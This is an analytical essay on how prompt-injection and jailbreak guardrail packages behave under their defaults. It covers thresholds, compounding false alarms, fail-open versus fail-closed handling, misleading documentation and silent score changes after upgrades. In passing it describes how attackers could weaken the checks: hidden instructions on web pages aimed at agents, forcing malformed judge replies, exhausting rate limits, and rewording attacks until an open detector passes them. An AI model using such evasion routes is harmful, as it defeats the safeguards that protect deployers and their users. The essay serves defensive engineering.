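Two applications can run the same scanner at the same threshold and still have different error rates. One reason is that a detector can read only a limited amount of text at once, often 512 tokens, or fewer than 400 words of English. According to Protect AI, LLM Guard has cut longer prompts to the detector's maximum length since version 0.3.1 (November 2023). The verdict then covers only the part that the detector read. Scanners that use a general-purpose model as a judge can usually read more text. In NeMo Guardrails, the default limit for a judge's prompt is 16,000 characters, including the instructions.

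LLM Guard also has a setting for how the injection scanner divides the text. Protect AI's usage example sets it to `FULL`, so the detector scores the whole prompt at once and the scanner compares that score with the threshold. Since version 0.3.7, deployers have also been able to choose sentence matching, which scores each sentence separately. Protect AI introduced this "for better accuracy" and warned that it would be slower. It also suggests trying another match type, especially for longer prompts. This makes sense because sentence matching gives a single suspicious sentence its own score, and few sentences are long enough to exceed the window.

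The third setting is model size. LLM Guard's server loads lighter models than its library does. Protect AI publishes "base" and "small" editions of its second injection detector on Hugging Face, but its changelog doesn't name the lighter models that the server loads.

A smaller detector can be faster but miss more attacks. Meta's PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The smaller model takes about 19 milliseconds per text on a data-centre GPU, compared with 92 for the larger one. At a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private English test set, Chennabasappa and colleagues found that the larger model missed 2.5% of attacks and the smaller one missed 11.3%.

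But the smaller model had the higher area under the curve (AUC) on the same English test, at 0.995 against 0.98 for the larger model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It summarises performance across every possible threshold, so a detector can have the higher AUC and still miss more attacks at the strict threshold a deployer would use. On the multilingual test set, the smaller model did worse on AUC as well, at 0.942 against 0.995, so a deployer with customers in several languages has more reason to avoid it.

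Before version 0.3.12, the detector in LLM Guard could also change without the deployer installing anything new. In that release, Protect AI tied every model to a fixed revision so that the same LLM Guard code always loads the same model.

### How false positives add up

A deployer who adds scanners also adds false alarms, even if each scanner is accurate on its own. Suppose that a message fails if any scanner flags it. A harmless message then gets through only if every scanner passes it. If scanner *i* has a false-positive rate of *fᵢ* and the scanners err independently, the probability of that is the product of all the (1 − *fᵢ*), so

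combined false-positive rate = 1 − ∏(1 − fᵢ).

If five scanners each flag 2% of harmless messages, together they flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If all 14 scanners in Protect AI's demo had that rate, together they would flag about 25%. To keep the combined rate of five scanners to 1%, each would need a rate of about 0.2%.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one scanner catches an attack, with detection rates in place of false-positive rates, but only scanners that look for that kind of attack add much. A toxicity scanner will rarely catch a politely worded injection. If an application receives 99,900 harmless messages and each scanner has a 2% false-positive rate, going from one injection scanner to five assorted scanners would raise the number of false alarms from about 2,000 to about 9,600 and might catch hardly any more injections. The extra scanners may still be worth having for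 the toxic messages and leaked passwords they find. But if a maintainer sets a tolerable false-positive rate for each scanner separately, the combined rate for the package may still be too high.

Sentence matching has the same effect within a single scanner. If one flagged sentence is enough to fail a message, and the detector wrongly flags a harmless sentence with probability *g*, the false-positive rate for a message of *n* sentences is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. With *g* at 1%:

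| Sentences in the message | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% |

Switching to sentence matching would make little difference for a deployer whose users ask one-line questions. If users paste in long emails, the deployer might have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged only one harmless sentence in 2,000 to bring the false alarm rate for a 20-sentence email back to 1%. Splitting a long document into segments to fit the window increases the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

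Checking an agent at every step also raises the chance of a false alarm. OpenAI's prompt-injection detection runs before and after each tool call, so a task with ten tool calls goes through 20 checks. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, 18.2% of harmless tasks would have at least one false alarm.

But errors are seldom independent. Two detectors trained on similar examples tend to flag the same harmless texts, and the sentences of one email share a topic and a writer. The combined rate lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. For five scanners at 2% each, it is 2% if they all flag the same messages and 10% if no two flag the same one. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 9.6%, close to the maximum, so a deployer who uses it will usually overestimate the false alarms.

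Correlation also concentrates false alarms on particular people. Suppose a tenth of an application's harmless messages come from its IT support staff, and each of the five scanners flags 20% of those messages and none of the others. Each scanner still has an overall rate of 2%. If the scanners err independently within the support staff's messages, the combined rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 6.7%, which is lower than 9.6%. But all of those false alarms fall on the support staff, and 67% of their harmless messages set off an alarm. With Red Hat's sample patterns it could be worse, since a single scanner would flag every message containing the word "password".

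## What happens when a check fires or breaks?

Whether the support staff notice any of those false alarms depends on what the package does after a scanner flags a text. Some packages block the request by default, while others only log the flag and pass the text on. A package also needs a rule for when a scanner fails to return a result, perhaps because a server is down or a judge model's output is in the wrong format.

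### After a hit in Guardrails AI

In Guardrails AI, the `on_fail` parameter sets the action each validator takes on failure. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* demonstrates the "noop" setting with a personal-data validator and a sentence that contains a name and an email address. The program continues and prints "guarded just fine". The result has `validation_passed` set to False, but `validated_output` is the original sentence, with the name and address still in it. An application that forwards `validated_output` without checking `validation_passed` therefore forwards any personal data the validator found. According to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the package also records the failure in a history that the application's code can access.

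The other actions change what the caller gets. "Exception" raises an error, which ends the request unless the application catches it. "Fix" returns the same sentence with placeholders in place of the name and address, and `validation_passed` is True. A deployer can also supply a function whose return value replaces the text.

Few of the alternatives help against an injection. Not every validator can fix the text it flags, and it's hard to see what a repaired injection would look like. Even fixing a rude word can give an odd result. In Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions*, a simple validator turns "damn you!" into "you!". Asking the model to try again makes sense for its own answer, but not for a user's message. If the application streams its answers, only "noop" and "exception" are available. Guardrails AI recommends exceptions for complex applications, because the code can then respond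 differently to different failures.

Guardrails AI's documentation is inconsistent about the default action when validation fails. According to *Migrating to 0.6.0*, that version changes the default from "noop" to "exception". Under the old default, developers had to choose another action or check the result themselves, and new users couldn't tell whether their validators were working. But *Use on_fail actions* still gives "noop" as the default, as do the code signatures on the pages for the jailbreak validator and the community-written injection validator.

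Those pages may be out of date. The jailbreak validator dates from September 2024 and accepts any version of the library from 0.5.10, so its page may describe the older behaviour. The validators may also set "noop" themselves, in which case the library's new default wouldn't apply to them. A deployer can find out by running the example on the jailbreak validator's page, which submits a "Do Anything Now" prompt without setting an action. If the program stops with an error, the default in the installed version is "exception", and if it finishes without one, the default is "noop". A deployer who sets `on_fail` explicitly doesn't depend on the default.

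The change can surprise deployers who upgrade. An application written for version 0.5 that doesn't catch exceptions would start failing on every hit, including the false alarms it had only been logging. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 99,900 harmless messages would produce 999 errors.

### Tripwires and tool calls

After a violation, OpenAI's package raises an exception called a tripwire. Blocking is the default, so a deployer who wants to handle violations differently has to suppress the tripwire.

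OpenAI runs input checks at the same time as the model call, so the deployer may be charged for an answer before the tripwire raises an exception and withholds it. NeMo Guardrails normally finishes its input checks before calling the model. According to NVIDIA's *Runtime Security FAQ*, NeMo's IORails engine can also run both at once to save time on the many prompts that are safe, and it discards the answer if a check fires.

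By default, `block_on_tool_violations` is False, so an agent's tool call that violates a check is rejected, but the agent continues. Setting it to True makes a violation halt the agent.

Suppose a deployer has added prompt-injection detection to an agent that is comparing prices on ten websites, and one page contains hidden instructions. If the check catches them, the agent loses that page under the default setting and can finish the comparison with the other nine. Under the strict setting, the whole task ends. The difference matters most for false alarms. If 20 checks per task give 18.2% of harmless tasks at least one false alarm, the strict setting would halt all of those tasks, while under the default each would lose a step or two.

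Continuing after a detection also gives an attacker more attempts. If three of the ten pages contain differently worded injections, and the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. An agent that halts at the first detection is exposed only if the check misses the first injection, which happens 20% of the time. The default is therefore better suited to an agent that compares prices than to one that can spend money.

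### When a check gives no verdict

The packages differ more in how they handle their own failures. The table includes any-guardrail, a Mozilla.ai library that provides a single interface to detectors from different developers. One of these detectors is SusFactor, 0DIN's injection and jailbreak classifier, and its entry comes from the library's *SusFactor* page.

| Package and check | What goes wrong | What happens by default | Version or date |
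|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails, any check | The check cannot run | Fails open | Undated documentation |
| LLM Guard, server edition | The scan takes too long | The server returns an error without a verdict | Server code from about early 2024 |
| NeMo Guardrails, output rails while streaming | The rail's action fails | Fails closed | 0.24.0 |
| NeMo Guardrails, content safety | The package can't parse the judge's reply | Reports an error | 0.24.0 |
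| NeMo Guardrails, jailbreak check | The detection server gives no result | Not stated in the function's reference entry | Undated documentation |
| any-guardrail, SusFactor | The detector returns no scores | Fails closed | Undated documentation |

OpenAI's name for its default, "Fail-Safe Mode", is confusing, because in security "fail-safe" usually means refusing access when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *types python* reference lists two fields in a check's result that record the failure, `execution_failed` and one that holds the original error. But the program in OpenAI's quickstart handles only tripwires and never reads those fields, so a deployer who copies it won't notice that a check has stopped working. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to True turns these failures into exceptions. OpenAI's *TypeScript Quickstart* describes the same default, as does Mend's *Error handling* for Mend's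 own package.

LLM Guard's server leaves the application to decide whether to continue when a scan fails. Protect AI sets a time limit of 10 seconds for scanning a prompt and 30 for scanning an output. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the server's code with features that match versions 0.3.9 and 0.3.10. In that copy, a scan that exceeds the limit returns an HTTP 408 (request timeout) error with no flag or scores. The sample program in Protect AI's *API Client* defines one exception for a malicious prompt and another for a failed request. The application fails closed if both exceptions stop the program, but it fails open if the deployer catches the failed-request exception and lets the program continue.

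In the Hugging Face copy, the time limit may not shorten the wait for a reply. Python has to wait for the unfinished scan before the server can send its error, so a 40-second scan would probably delay the reply by about 40 seconds, not 10. Protect AI recommends loading the detectors only when the first request arrives, to avoid failed health checks at startup, but loading them then could push the first prompt past the limit.

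NVIDIA has been fixing cases in which NeMo Guardrails failed open without warning. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 no longer treats an unreadable content-safety reply as a passed check. Also in that version, an endpoint that applications use to check messages without generating an answer now returns an error instead of a pass if the requested rails can't run on the messages supplied. Earlier versions still have both problems.

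Version 0.24.0 also made the IORails engine distinguish a policy violation from a broken rail. A deployer may not be using IORails, though. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, IORails was opt-in in version 0.21.0, and the package used the LLMRails engine by default.

The jailbreak check is the least clear case. It can send text to a separate detection server, but without a server address it runs inside the application, which NVIDIA intends only for testing. NVIDIA's reference entry, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.actions*, describes a function that returns True or False, with no separate value for a server that doesn't answer. If the function returned False in that case, the check would fail open, and the application couldn't distinguish the failure from a clean message. The local classifier does raise an error if it can't find a model to load.

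any-guardrail handles the missing verdict more clearly. When SusFactor's detector returns no scores, the library marks the text as invalid and adds a `parse_failure` flag. The application blocks the text if it acts on the first value, and the second tells staff that they have a broken detector and not an attack.

Guardrails AI's documented rules for errors concern the application's own model. If a call to the model fails because of a lost connection or a rate limit, the package retries with growing delays of up to 60 seconds. The examples in *Use on_fail actions* catch every kind of exception and report it as a failed validation. An application that used this code would fail closed if a validator crashed, but its log would record the crash as a violation. Catching only `ValidationError`, which Guardrails AI's *Errors* page reserves for validation failures, would distinguish violations from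 crashes.

LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck relies on an outside service, Together, for its judge model, so the judge can become unavailable even when the deployer's own machines are working. A deployer can test this case by removing the Together API key and running an agent on a known attack.

### How much protection a failure costs

A scanner stops an attack only if it is working, detects the attack, and has the power to block it. So

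share of attacks stopped = detection rate × share of calls on which the check works × share of hits enforced.

Each term applies to attacks, not to all traffic, and the detection rate counts only calls on which the check works. With a detection rate of 80%:

| Situation | Check works | Hits enforced | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, every hit blocked | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 2% of calls fail open | 98% | 100% | 78.4% |
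| As above, but half the hits reach code that ignores the flag | 98% | 50% | 39.2% |
| As above, but the action only logs hits | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Misspelt name for the judge model, failing open | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Brief random failures reduce protection by only 1.6 percentage points here, but a non-blocking action or a permanent configuration mistake removes it entirely. OpenAI's own example of an execution error, an invalid model name, is a permanent mistake, and the default lets traffic through until someone corrects it.

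The gateway LiteLLM treats an unavailable scanner differently from a configuration error. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes its connection to a Palo Alto Networks scanner. By default, the gateway blocks requests when the scanner is unavailable. Deployers can change that to "allow", but configuration errors always block requests. This seems better than OpenAI's rule, since a deployer can correct a misspelt name in a minute if something alerts them to it.

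### Choosing between open and closed

If the check in the second row failed closed, it would also stop the 2% of attacks that arrived while it was down, raising the total from 78.4% to 80.4%. But it would block the 2% of harmless messages that arrived then, too. In the invented application with 100 attacks among 100,000 messages, it would stop two more attacks and block 1,998 harmless messages. Without a score, the deployer has only the base rate to judge by, so failing closed would be worth it only if a missed attack was more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

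That calculation assumes that failures happen at random, but attackers may be able to cause them. They could send text designed to make a judge reply in the wrong format, or enough messages to use up the judge's rate limit. Suppose ten of the 100 attacks deliberately break the check and the other 90 meet the usual 2% failure rate. The check then breaks on an average of 11.8 attacks, and a package that fails open stops 70.6% of the 100. Failing closed becomes worthwhile when a missed attack is about 169 times as bad as a false alarm. If an attacker could break the check every time, its detection rate would have no effect on how many attacks were stopped.

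Failing open is reasonable for a shop whose chatbot answers delivery questions. If the chatbot failed closed, an outage at the scanning service would make it unavailable to every customer, and an attacker has little to gain from exploiting it. Failing open is also easier to justify if other controls still work during the outage, such as a rule that a person must approve each payment.

The argument from availability is weaker when the judge and the application's model both run on OpenAI's service. An outage that stops the judge will often stop the application too, so failing closed blocks few extra answers. It blocks more when the application's model runs on the deployer's own machines, which OpenAI Guardrails also supports, and only the judge is remote.

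The agent that reads incoming email and makes payments should fail closed, because otherwise it would keep acting on strangers' messages with nothing checking them. During an outage, the deployer could switch off just the payment tool and let the agent keep summarising email.

Failing closed also makes faults easier to notice. NeMo Guardrails user venki-lfc filed the issue *bug: content blocked for any user query by content safety check* after the check blocked even "Hi!". Whatever the cause, the problem was obvious from the first message. If the check had passed everything instead, the chatbot would have seemed to work.

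A package can fail closed only if it tries to run the check. cdot65's *Fail modes* describes a community plugin for Prisma AIRS with a mode in which the model decides whether to scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, the plugin gets no error, so it doesn't block the message.

### Logging hits without blocking them

A deployer who doesn't yet know how often a scanner will flag ordinary customers has a good reason to start without blocking. After 10,000 messages, staff can read the flagged ones and count the false alarms. This gives a false-positive rate for their own traffic but not a detection rate, because any attacks the scanner missed are among the unflagged messages, which nobody read.

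The gateway Apache APISIX has a plugin for Lakera's scanner, *ai lakera guard*, whose default action is "block". Deployers who only want monitoring have to choose "alert", which logs the hit and lets the request through. Guardrails AI defaults to "noop", so its deployers could be monitoring without having decided to, and might think they had protection.

The APISIX plugin has a separate setting for errors, `fail_open`, which is false by default and still applies in alert mode. A deployer who changed only the mode to "alert" would let through every prompt that Lakera flagged but block every prompt that Lakera couldn't check. To run a trial without blocking customers' prompts, the deployer has to change both settings.

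## What does the documentation tell a deployer about the defaults?

A deployer can correct a setting like `fail_open` only after learning that it exists, usually from the project's documentation. For a threshold, the deployer also needs to know why the maintainer chose it, what data the choice was based on, what error rates it produces, which detector those rates apply to, and how to adjust it. NVIDIA's documentation for one check, which misses more than two thirds of jailbreaks, comes closest to covering all of this.

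| Scanner | Threshold given | Reason or data | Error rates | Detector named | Tuning advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, length per perplexity | 89.79 | Mean for jailbreaks from public datasets | At the default | `gpt2-large` | No values for other languages or code |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 0.5, in an example | None | On the detector's model card, with no threshold | DeBERTa, second version | Try another match type |
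| OpenAI Guardrails, jailbreak | 0.7, in an example | None | For four judges, but not at 0.7 | The deployer picks the judge | 0.6 to 0.9, on the TypeScript page only |
| Guardrails AI, community-written injection validator | 0.8 | None in the description | None in the description | GPT-3.5 Turbo unless changed | None in the description |
| LlamaFirewall, PromptGuard 2 | None in the tutorial | None in the tutorial | In the research paper, at thresholds chosen for the tests | Yes, in two sizes | Split long prompts |
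| any-guardrail, Prompt Guard 2 | Whichever class is more likely | Follows from the detector's two classes | At the default | Yes, in two sizes | None |
| Cloudflare, injection score | No default; suggests 20, 30 or 50 | Effects described in words | None | No | Log, review, adjust, then block |

### Speed without accuracy

Protect AI's performance figures for LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner are all about speed. The company timed the scanner on eight combinations of server and software. The average was 213 milliseconds on an ordinary Amazon server and under 8 milliseconds on a GPU with ONNX, a format that makes models run faster. The company ran each combination five times, which is very few for the 99th percentiles in the table.

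The "QPS" column lists 1,803.91 for the ordinary server. QPS normally means queries per second, but this figure can't be a query rate, because the scanner takes 213 milliseconds per prompt and would get through only about 4.7 prompts per second, scanning one at a time. The figure equals the length of the test input, 384, divided by the average time in seconds.

On the detector's Hugging Face model card, Protect AI reports the error rates and compares the detector with its predecessor on the same prompts. Precision rose from 90.9% to 91.59% and the detection rate from 99.6% to 99.74%, which means the false-positive rate fell from about 10% to about 9%. The comparison is useful for deciding whether to upgrade, but the card doesn't state the threshold.

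The scanner's page also omits the model card's warning about jailbreaks and its statement that the detector handles only English. The only link under "Examples" on the scanner's page goes to JailbreakChat, a collection of jailbreaks, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the scanner stops jailbreaks.

### Which value does the example give you?

Protect AI's example sets the scanner's threshold to 0.5, while the slider in LLM Guard's online demo starts at 0.75. A deployer who tries prompts in the demo and then copies the example would get a stricter scanner than the one they tried.

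A deployer can't learn from either number which threshold the code uses when none is passed. The sample programs by Ben and Cankurt both rely on that default, because they create the scanner with empty brackets, `PromptInjection()`. Running `inspect.signature(PromptInjection)` in Python shows the default for the installed version. Deployers of the server edition can find the thresholds in `config/scanners.yml`, since Protect AI doesn't list them on its API page.

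On that page, Protect AI also recommends turning on two settings for caching results, but according to its changelog, it removed caching from the server in version 0.3.14 because caching caused problems with multiple workers.

A mistake in an example can do more harm than a poor threshold. Ben's sample program stores LLM Guard's three results as `sanitized`, `results` and `valid`, and raises an error if `valid` is false. In Cankurt's program, the third result holds the risk scores, and Protect AI's own example for a single scanner uses the same order of text, flag and score. If that order is right, `valid` in Ben's program is a dictionary of scores, which Python treats as true unless it's empty, so the program would never raise the error and every injection would reach the model.

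### What the benchmark tables measure

OpenAI's benchmark for its jailbreak check has no results at 0.7, but it helps a deployer choose a judge. With `gpt-5-mini`, about one alarm in six was false on the balanced sample, and a typical check took 7 seconds. The older `gpt-4.1-mini` was the better choice, because it raised far fewer false alarms at the 80% and 90% detection rates and took less than a quarter of the time.

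The detection rates mostly reflect one kind of attack. Of the 18,673 attacks in OpenAI's pool, 14,000 come from the Red Queen collection, 4,136 from a set of multi-turn attacks by Tom Gibbs and 537 from Scale's MHJ dataset. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 58 from MHJ. A judge could miss all 58 and its detection rate would fall by less than three percentage points.

`gpt-4.1` wrote all the harmless conversations, so they vary less than real customers' messages would. OpenAI had it expand each of a set of ordinary prompts into a five-turn dialogue. OpenAI left out prompts labelled adversarial, which would exclude any harmless request phrased like a jailbreak. A company whose customers write fiction or role-play can expect more false alarms than the table implies.

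OpenAI gives tuning advice too, but only on the TypeScript version of the page. It suggests starting at 0.7, going up to 0.8 or 0.9 to reduce false positives on "benign-but-edgy prompts", and going down towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It adds that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. Raising the threshold to 0.9 may not help with the sample judge, `gpt-4.1-mini`, since it seems to assign its highest confidence to many of its false positives.

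Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail has the most informative format. For each result, its pages list the dataset, the metric, the threshold, the software that ran the test and any contamination (usually meaning that the detector may have seen the test data during training). The threshold is listed as "native-valid", which is apparently the library's own pass-or-fail verdict. For the detectors *Prompt Guard 2* and *PIGuard*, that verdict is based on the more likely of two classes, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

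| Dataset and metric | Prompt Guard 2 | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| NotInject, false-positive rate | 3.2% | 8.4% (contamination warning) |
| Gandalf, detection rate | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| deepset_pi, F1 | 0.235 | 0.800 |
| BIPIA email, F1 | Not listed | 0.864 |
| BIPIA table, F1 | Not listed | 0.908 |

NotInject consists of harmless prompts with trigger words such as "ignore", so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. PIGuard has the higher false-alarm rate despite the warning about contamination, which usually makes a detector look better than it is.

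The NotInject sample may also have been small. The unrounded rates match 3 flagged texts out of 95 for Prompt Guard 2 and 8 out of 95 for PIGuard. If that was the sample size, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 9% for Prompt Guard 2 and about 4% to 16% for PIGuard. These overlap, so this result alone isn't enough to tell which detector raises fewer false alarms.

The F1 scores are harder to use. F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

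F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate).

Prompt Guard 2's score of 0.235 could mean that it caught 13% of the attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught every attack but 87% of its alarms were false. The first is more likely because Meta restricted this detector to explicit jailbreak techniques, but the two cases would call for opposite changes to the threshold. Publishing the detection and false-positive rates separately would show which is correct.

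Neither detector has a threshold parameter in any-guardrail, so a deployer who wants a different threshold has to apply it in the application's own code. The library returns the probability of an attack as `score`, which that code can compare with the deployer's threshold.

### Leaving the threshold to the customer

Cloudflare doesn't set a default threshold for its injection score, but it suggests three. Lower scores mean a prompt is more likely to be an attack. Blocking scores below 20 stops only high-confidence attempts, blocking below 30 is a "good balance for most applications", and blocking below 50 catches more attacks but also more legitimate prompts. Lowering the threshold makes Cloudflare's filter more lenient, which is the opposite of how LLM Guard works.

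Cloudflare recommends first logging every prompt that scores below 40 and reading the log. If many of the logged prompts are harmless, the customer lowers the threshold to, say, 25. If attacks are scoring above the threshold, the customer raises it to 50. The log won't show those attacks, so the customer has to find them another way, such as by sending test attacks. Once satisfied with the threshold, the customer turns on blocking.

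Cloudflare also suggests combining the score with other evidence, for example by blocking a request that scores below 30 only when it probably comes from a bot. Another option is to show a challenge to users who score below 40 instead of blocking them, which makes false alarms less disruptive.

Lakera does set a default, its "Paranoid" level, but its dashboard includes a simulator that shows how often each of the four levels would have flagged the customer's past traffic. With a base rate of *b*, a detection rate of *D* and a false-positive rate of *F*,

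share of traffic flagged − F = b × (D − F),

which can't be more than *b*. If one message in a thousand is an attack and a level flags 3% of traffic, its false-positive rate must be between 2.9% and 3.0%. A customer with few attackers can therefore read false-positive rates almost directly from the simulator. It says next to nothing about detection, because even catching every attack would add only 0.1 percentage points to the share flagged.

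Customers who choose the threshold need to know what the score means. AWS's *Score definitions* for Bedrock defines the score as a measure of how strongly a text matches a type of attack, not of how sure the model is. This severity score isn't a probability, so customers can't use it in a formula that weighs the harm of a missed attack against the harm of a false alarm.

### When the score changes underneath the application

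A new release may make the documentation inaccurate. Protect AI marked the new risk-score calculation in LLM Guard 0.3.16 as a breaking change, but the changelog doesn't give the old or new formula.

Suppose the old risk score was simply the detector's probability, *p*, and the new one measures how far *p* is above the scanner's threshold, *t*:

new risk = (p − t) ÷ (1 − t), or 0 if p is below t.

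These formulas are invented, but they show what can go wrong. With *t* at 0.5:

| Detector's probability | Old risk score | New risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An application that blocks anything with a risk score above 0.8 would block the second text before the upgrade and let it through afterwards. Even with the same detector and no change by the deployer, the upgrade would in effect raise the application's threshold on the detector's probability from 0.8 to 0.9, lowering both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

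An application that reads only the true-or-false flag avoids this problem, unless the flag's calculation also changed. The risk is greatest for deployers who handle different score ranges differently, such as by sending content with middling scores to staff and blocking content with high ones.

A change to the risk formula is harder to notice than most breaking changes, because the new formula still returns a number and the application keeps running. By contrast, when Protect AI changed how applications pass settings to its scanners in version 0.3.7, it warned that old-style calls would raise an error.

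Breaking changes are also hard to spot from the version number. Protect AI marked them in five 0.3 releases, each of which changed only the last part of the number. A deployer who pinned the package with `~=0.3.15`, which accepts any later 0.3 release, would have received the new formula automatically.

To upgrade safely, the deployer can run the same saved prompts through both releases. If the old cut-off flagged 120 of 10,000 prompts, the deployer finds the new cut-off that also flags 120. If both releases rank the prompts in the same order, these are the same 120 prompts and the operating point is unchanged. If the order has changed, the deployer has to read the prompts that only one release flags.

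Customers of a hosted service may not get to choose when to upgrade. In May 2025, Cloudflare's *Updated attack score model* (2025) announced that a new model was already running and that customers should expect some scores to change. The update was meant to reduce false positives in Cloudflare's score for ordinary web attacks, not prompt injection. A customer with a fixed rule such as "block below 20" would still have had a new operating point once the model changed.

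### A package nobody updates

LLM Guard no longer has this problem, since its repository became read-only in July 2026. Cankurt confirms the archiving and reports that Protect AI says it no longer maintains the project or its models on Hugging Face. The changelog entry for version 0.3.17 is an empty template.

Protect AI's *LLM Security* model collection on Hugging Face shows that the company last updated the second injection detector on May 28, 2024, more than two years before the archiving. When Protect AI launched that detector, it wrote that such models were cheap enough to retrain "potentially weekly". It also planned more accurate versions, but only for commercial partners.

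One advantage of a frozen package is that it keeps giving the same text the same score, so a deployer can measure the false-positive rate once and rely on it for as long as customers write about the same things.

The detection rate is less reliable because attackers adapt. Anyone can download the detector, reword an attack until it scores below 0.5 and use that attack against every application that copied the example. Attackers can do this to any open detector, but an active maintainer can add the attacks to the training data and release a better version. LLM Guard's deployers would have to retrain the detector themselves.

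The other scanners also become outdated. Ben points out that the secrets scanner won't recognise new formats for passwords and access keys. He sells a competing product, but his point holds because such a scanner searches for known patterns. Cankurt lists Python 3.10 to 3.12 as supported, so the package doesn't support applications that need a newer version.

A fork called *llm guardrails maintained* supports Python 3.13 and 3.14, which would solve the installation problem, and lets deployers change a scanner's sensitivity without reloading its model. Before relying on it to protect against injections, a deployer would need to check whether its detector has been retrained, because the 2024 model would miss the same attacks even with new code around it.

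### Why a maintainer might not publish error rates

Maintainers have a decent argument for leaving error rates out of the documentation. A rate measured in 2024 reflects that year's attacks, but readers may expect the same rate on their own traffic. Protect AI's detector, for example, raised far more false alarms on unfamiliar datasets.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detectors on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that even their ranking depends on the test. Transformer models, the family that includes DeBERTa, did best overall, but a much simpler detector based on word patterns was unexpectedly competitive on a benchmark with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. A maintainer who published only one of these tests could lead deployers to choose the wrong detector.

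But latency also varies between deployers because it depends on the machine, so Protect AI reported the machine, the input length and the number of runs alongside its latency figures. It could have reported error rates the same way, in a table with separate rows for customer questions, long emails and source code, each with a threshold and a date. NVIDIA and Mozilla.ai already publish parts of such a table.

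Protect AI also publishes the command for its speed test, so deployers can repeat the test on their own servers. A similar command for measuring false positives would need only a file of the deployer's own harmless messages. The file could be small. If the scanner flags none of 300 typical messages, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate on such messages is below 1%.

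## Do deployers keep the defaults, and whose defaults do they inherit?

A search of arXiv found no study that counts how many deployers have changed a threshold, a list of scanners or a response in any of the five main guardrail packages. The common view that most deployers never change the settings after installing a package is plausible.

The closest study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars, and recorded the safeguards visible in their code, configuration and tests. In 148 projects the model could run commands on the host machine. Of those, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation and 103 had sandboxing. The study counted which kinds of safeguard were present, so it doesn't show whether anyone had changed a guardrail's threshold.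 But Dai and colleagues recorded the exact version of each project they reviewed, so another researcher could search the same code for guardrail packages and their settings.

*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an interview study of people who build language models into products, quotes a practitioner who says his team was "not able to understand the sensitivity of the guardrails" it was building. The team learned from user feedback that a feature was blocking too much. Not understanding a guardrail's sensitivity is a believable reason for leaving its threshold alone, but this account comes from only one team.

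### Most settings stay put, but most users change something

Better counts exist for ordinary server software. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) studied how users configured a commercial storage system, called Storage-A in the paper, and two open-source programs, the Apache web server and the MySQL database. The storage company's support system recorded its customers' settings every week, so that dataset covers every customer on one version. For Apache and MySQL, the researchers collected configuration files that users had posted in forums and mailing lists. They also examined user-reported configuration errors.

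| | Storage-A | Apache | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | Many thousands | 168 | 260 |
| Settings studied | 412 | 90 | 221 |
| Settings changed by more than half of users | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Settings changed by fewer than 1% of users | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Reported errors caused by wrongly keeping a default | 45.4% | 17.5% | 53.3% |

The percentages in the third and fourth rows are shares of settings, not of users. Ten of Storage-A's settings were each changed by more than 90% of customers, so more than 90% of customers changed at least one setting. Many of the most frequently changed settings hold facts about the user's own system that the maker can't know in advance. Similarly, a deployer of a guardrail package has to fill in an account key or the address of a detection server, but can still leave every threshold at its default.

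Xu and colleagues also found that users more often change settings with a visible effect than settings tied to a program's internals. If guardrails follow the same pattern, deployers will change what happens after a hit more often than the threshold. They can see at once whether a request was blocked, but they need many messages to see the effect of moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7.

The last row of the table shows that keeping a default can be a mistake. In one case, Hadoop users kept a default that stored their data in a temporary folder, and they lost the data when the machines restarted. Those users found out about the problem, but a deployer whose injection threshold is too high may never learn which attacks got through.

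### What users of code scanners do

Static-analysis tools are closer to guardrails, because they scan source code for faults and raise false alarms. Beller, Bholanath and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis*, collected 168,214 configuration files for nine such tools, mostly from GitHub. For six of the tools, they compared the files with the defaults. The share that matched completely ranged from 5.4% for JSL, a JavaScript checker, to 46.7% for Pylint, a Python checker. The share across all six tools was about 12%, though more than four fifths of those files belong to one tool, JSHint.

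So most of these projects changed something, typically one rule, but over 80% of the files were never edited after they were created.

The sample contains only projects that had a configuration file, which weakens this apparent evidence against the common view. A project that installed a tool and left its settings unchanged would often have no such file. If there were one unchanged project without a file for every project in the sample, about 56% of all projects would be using the defaults.

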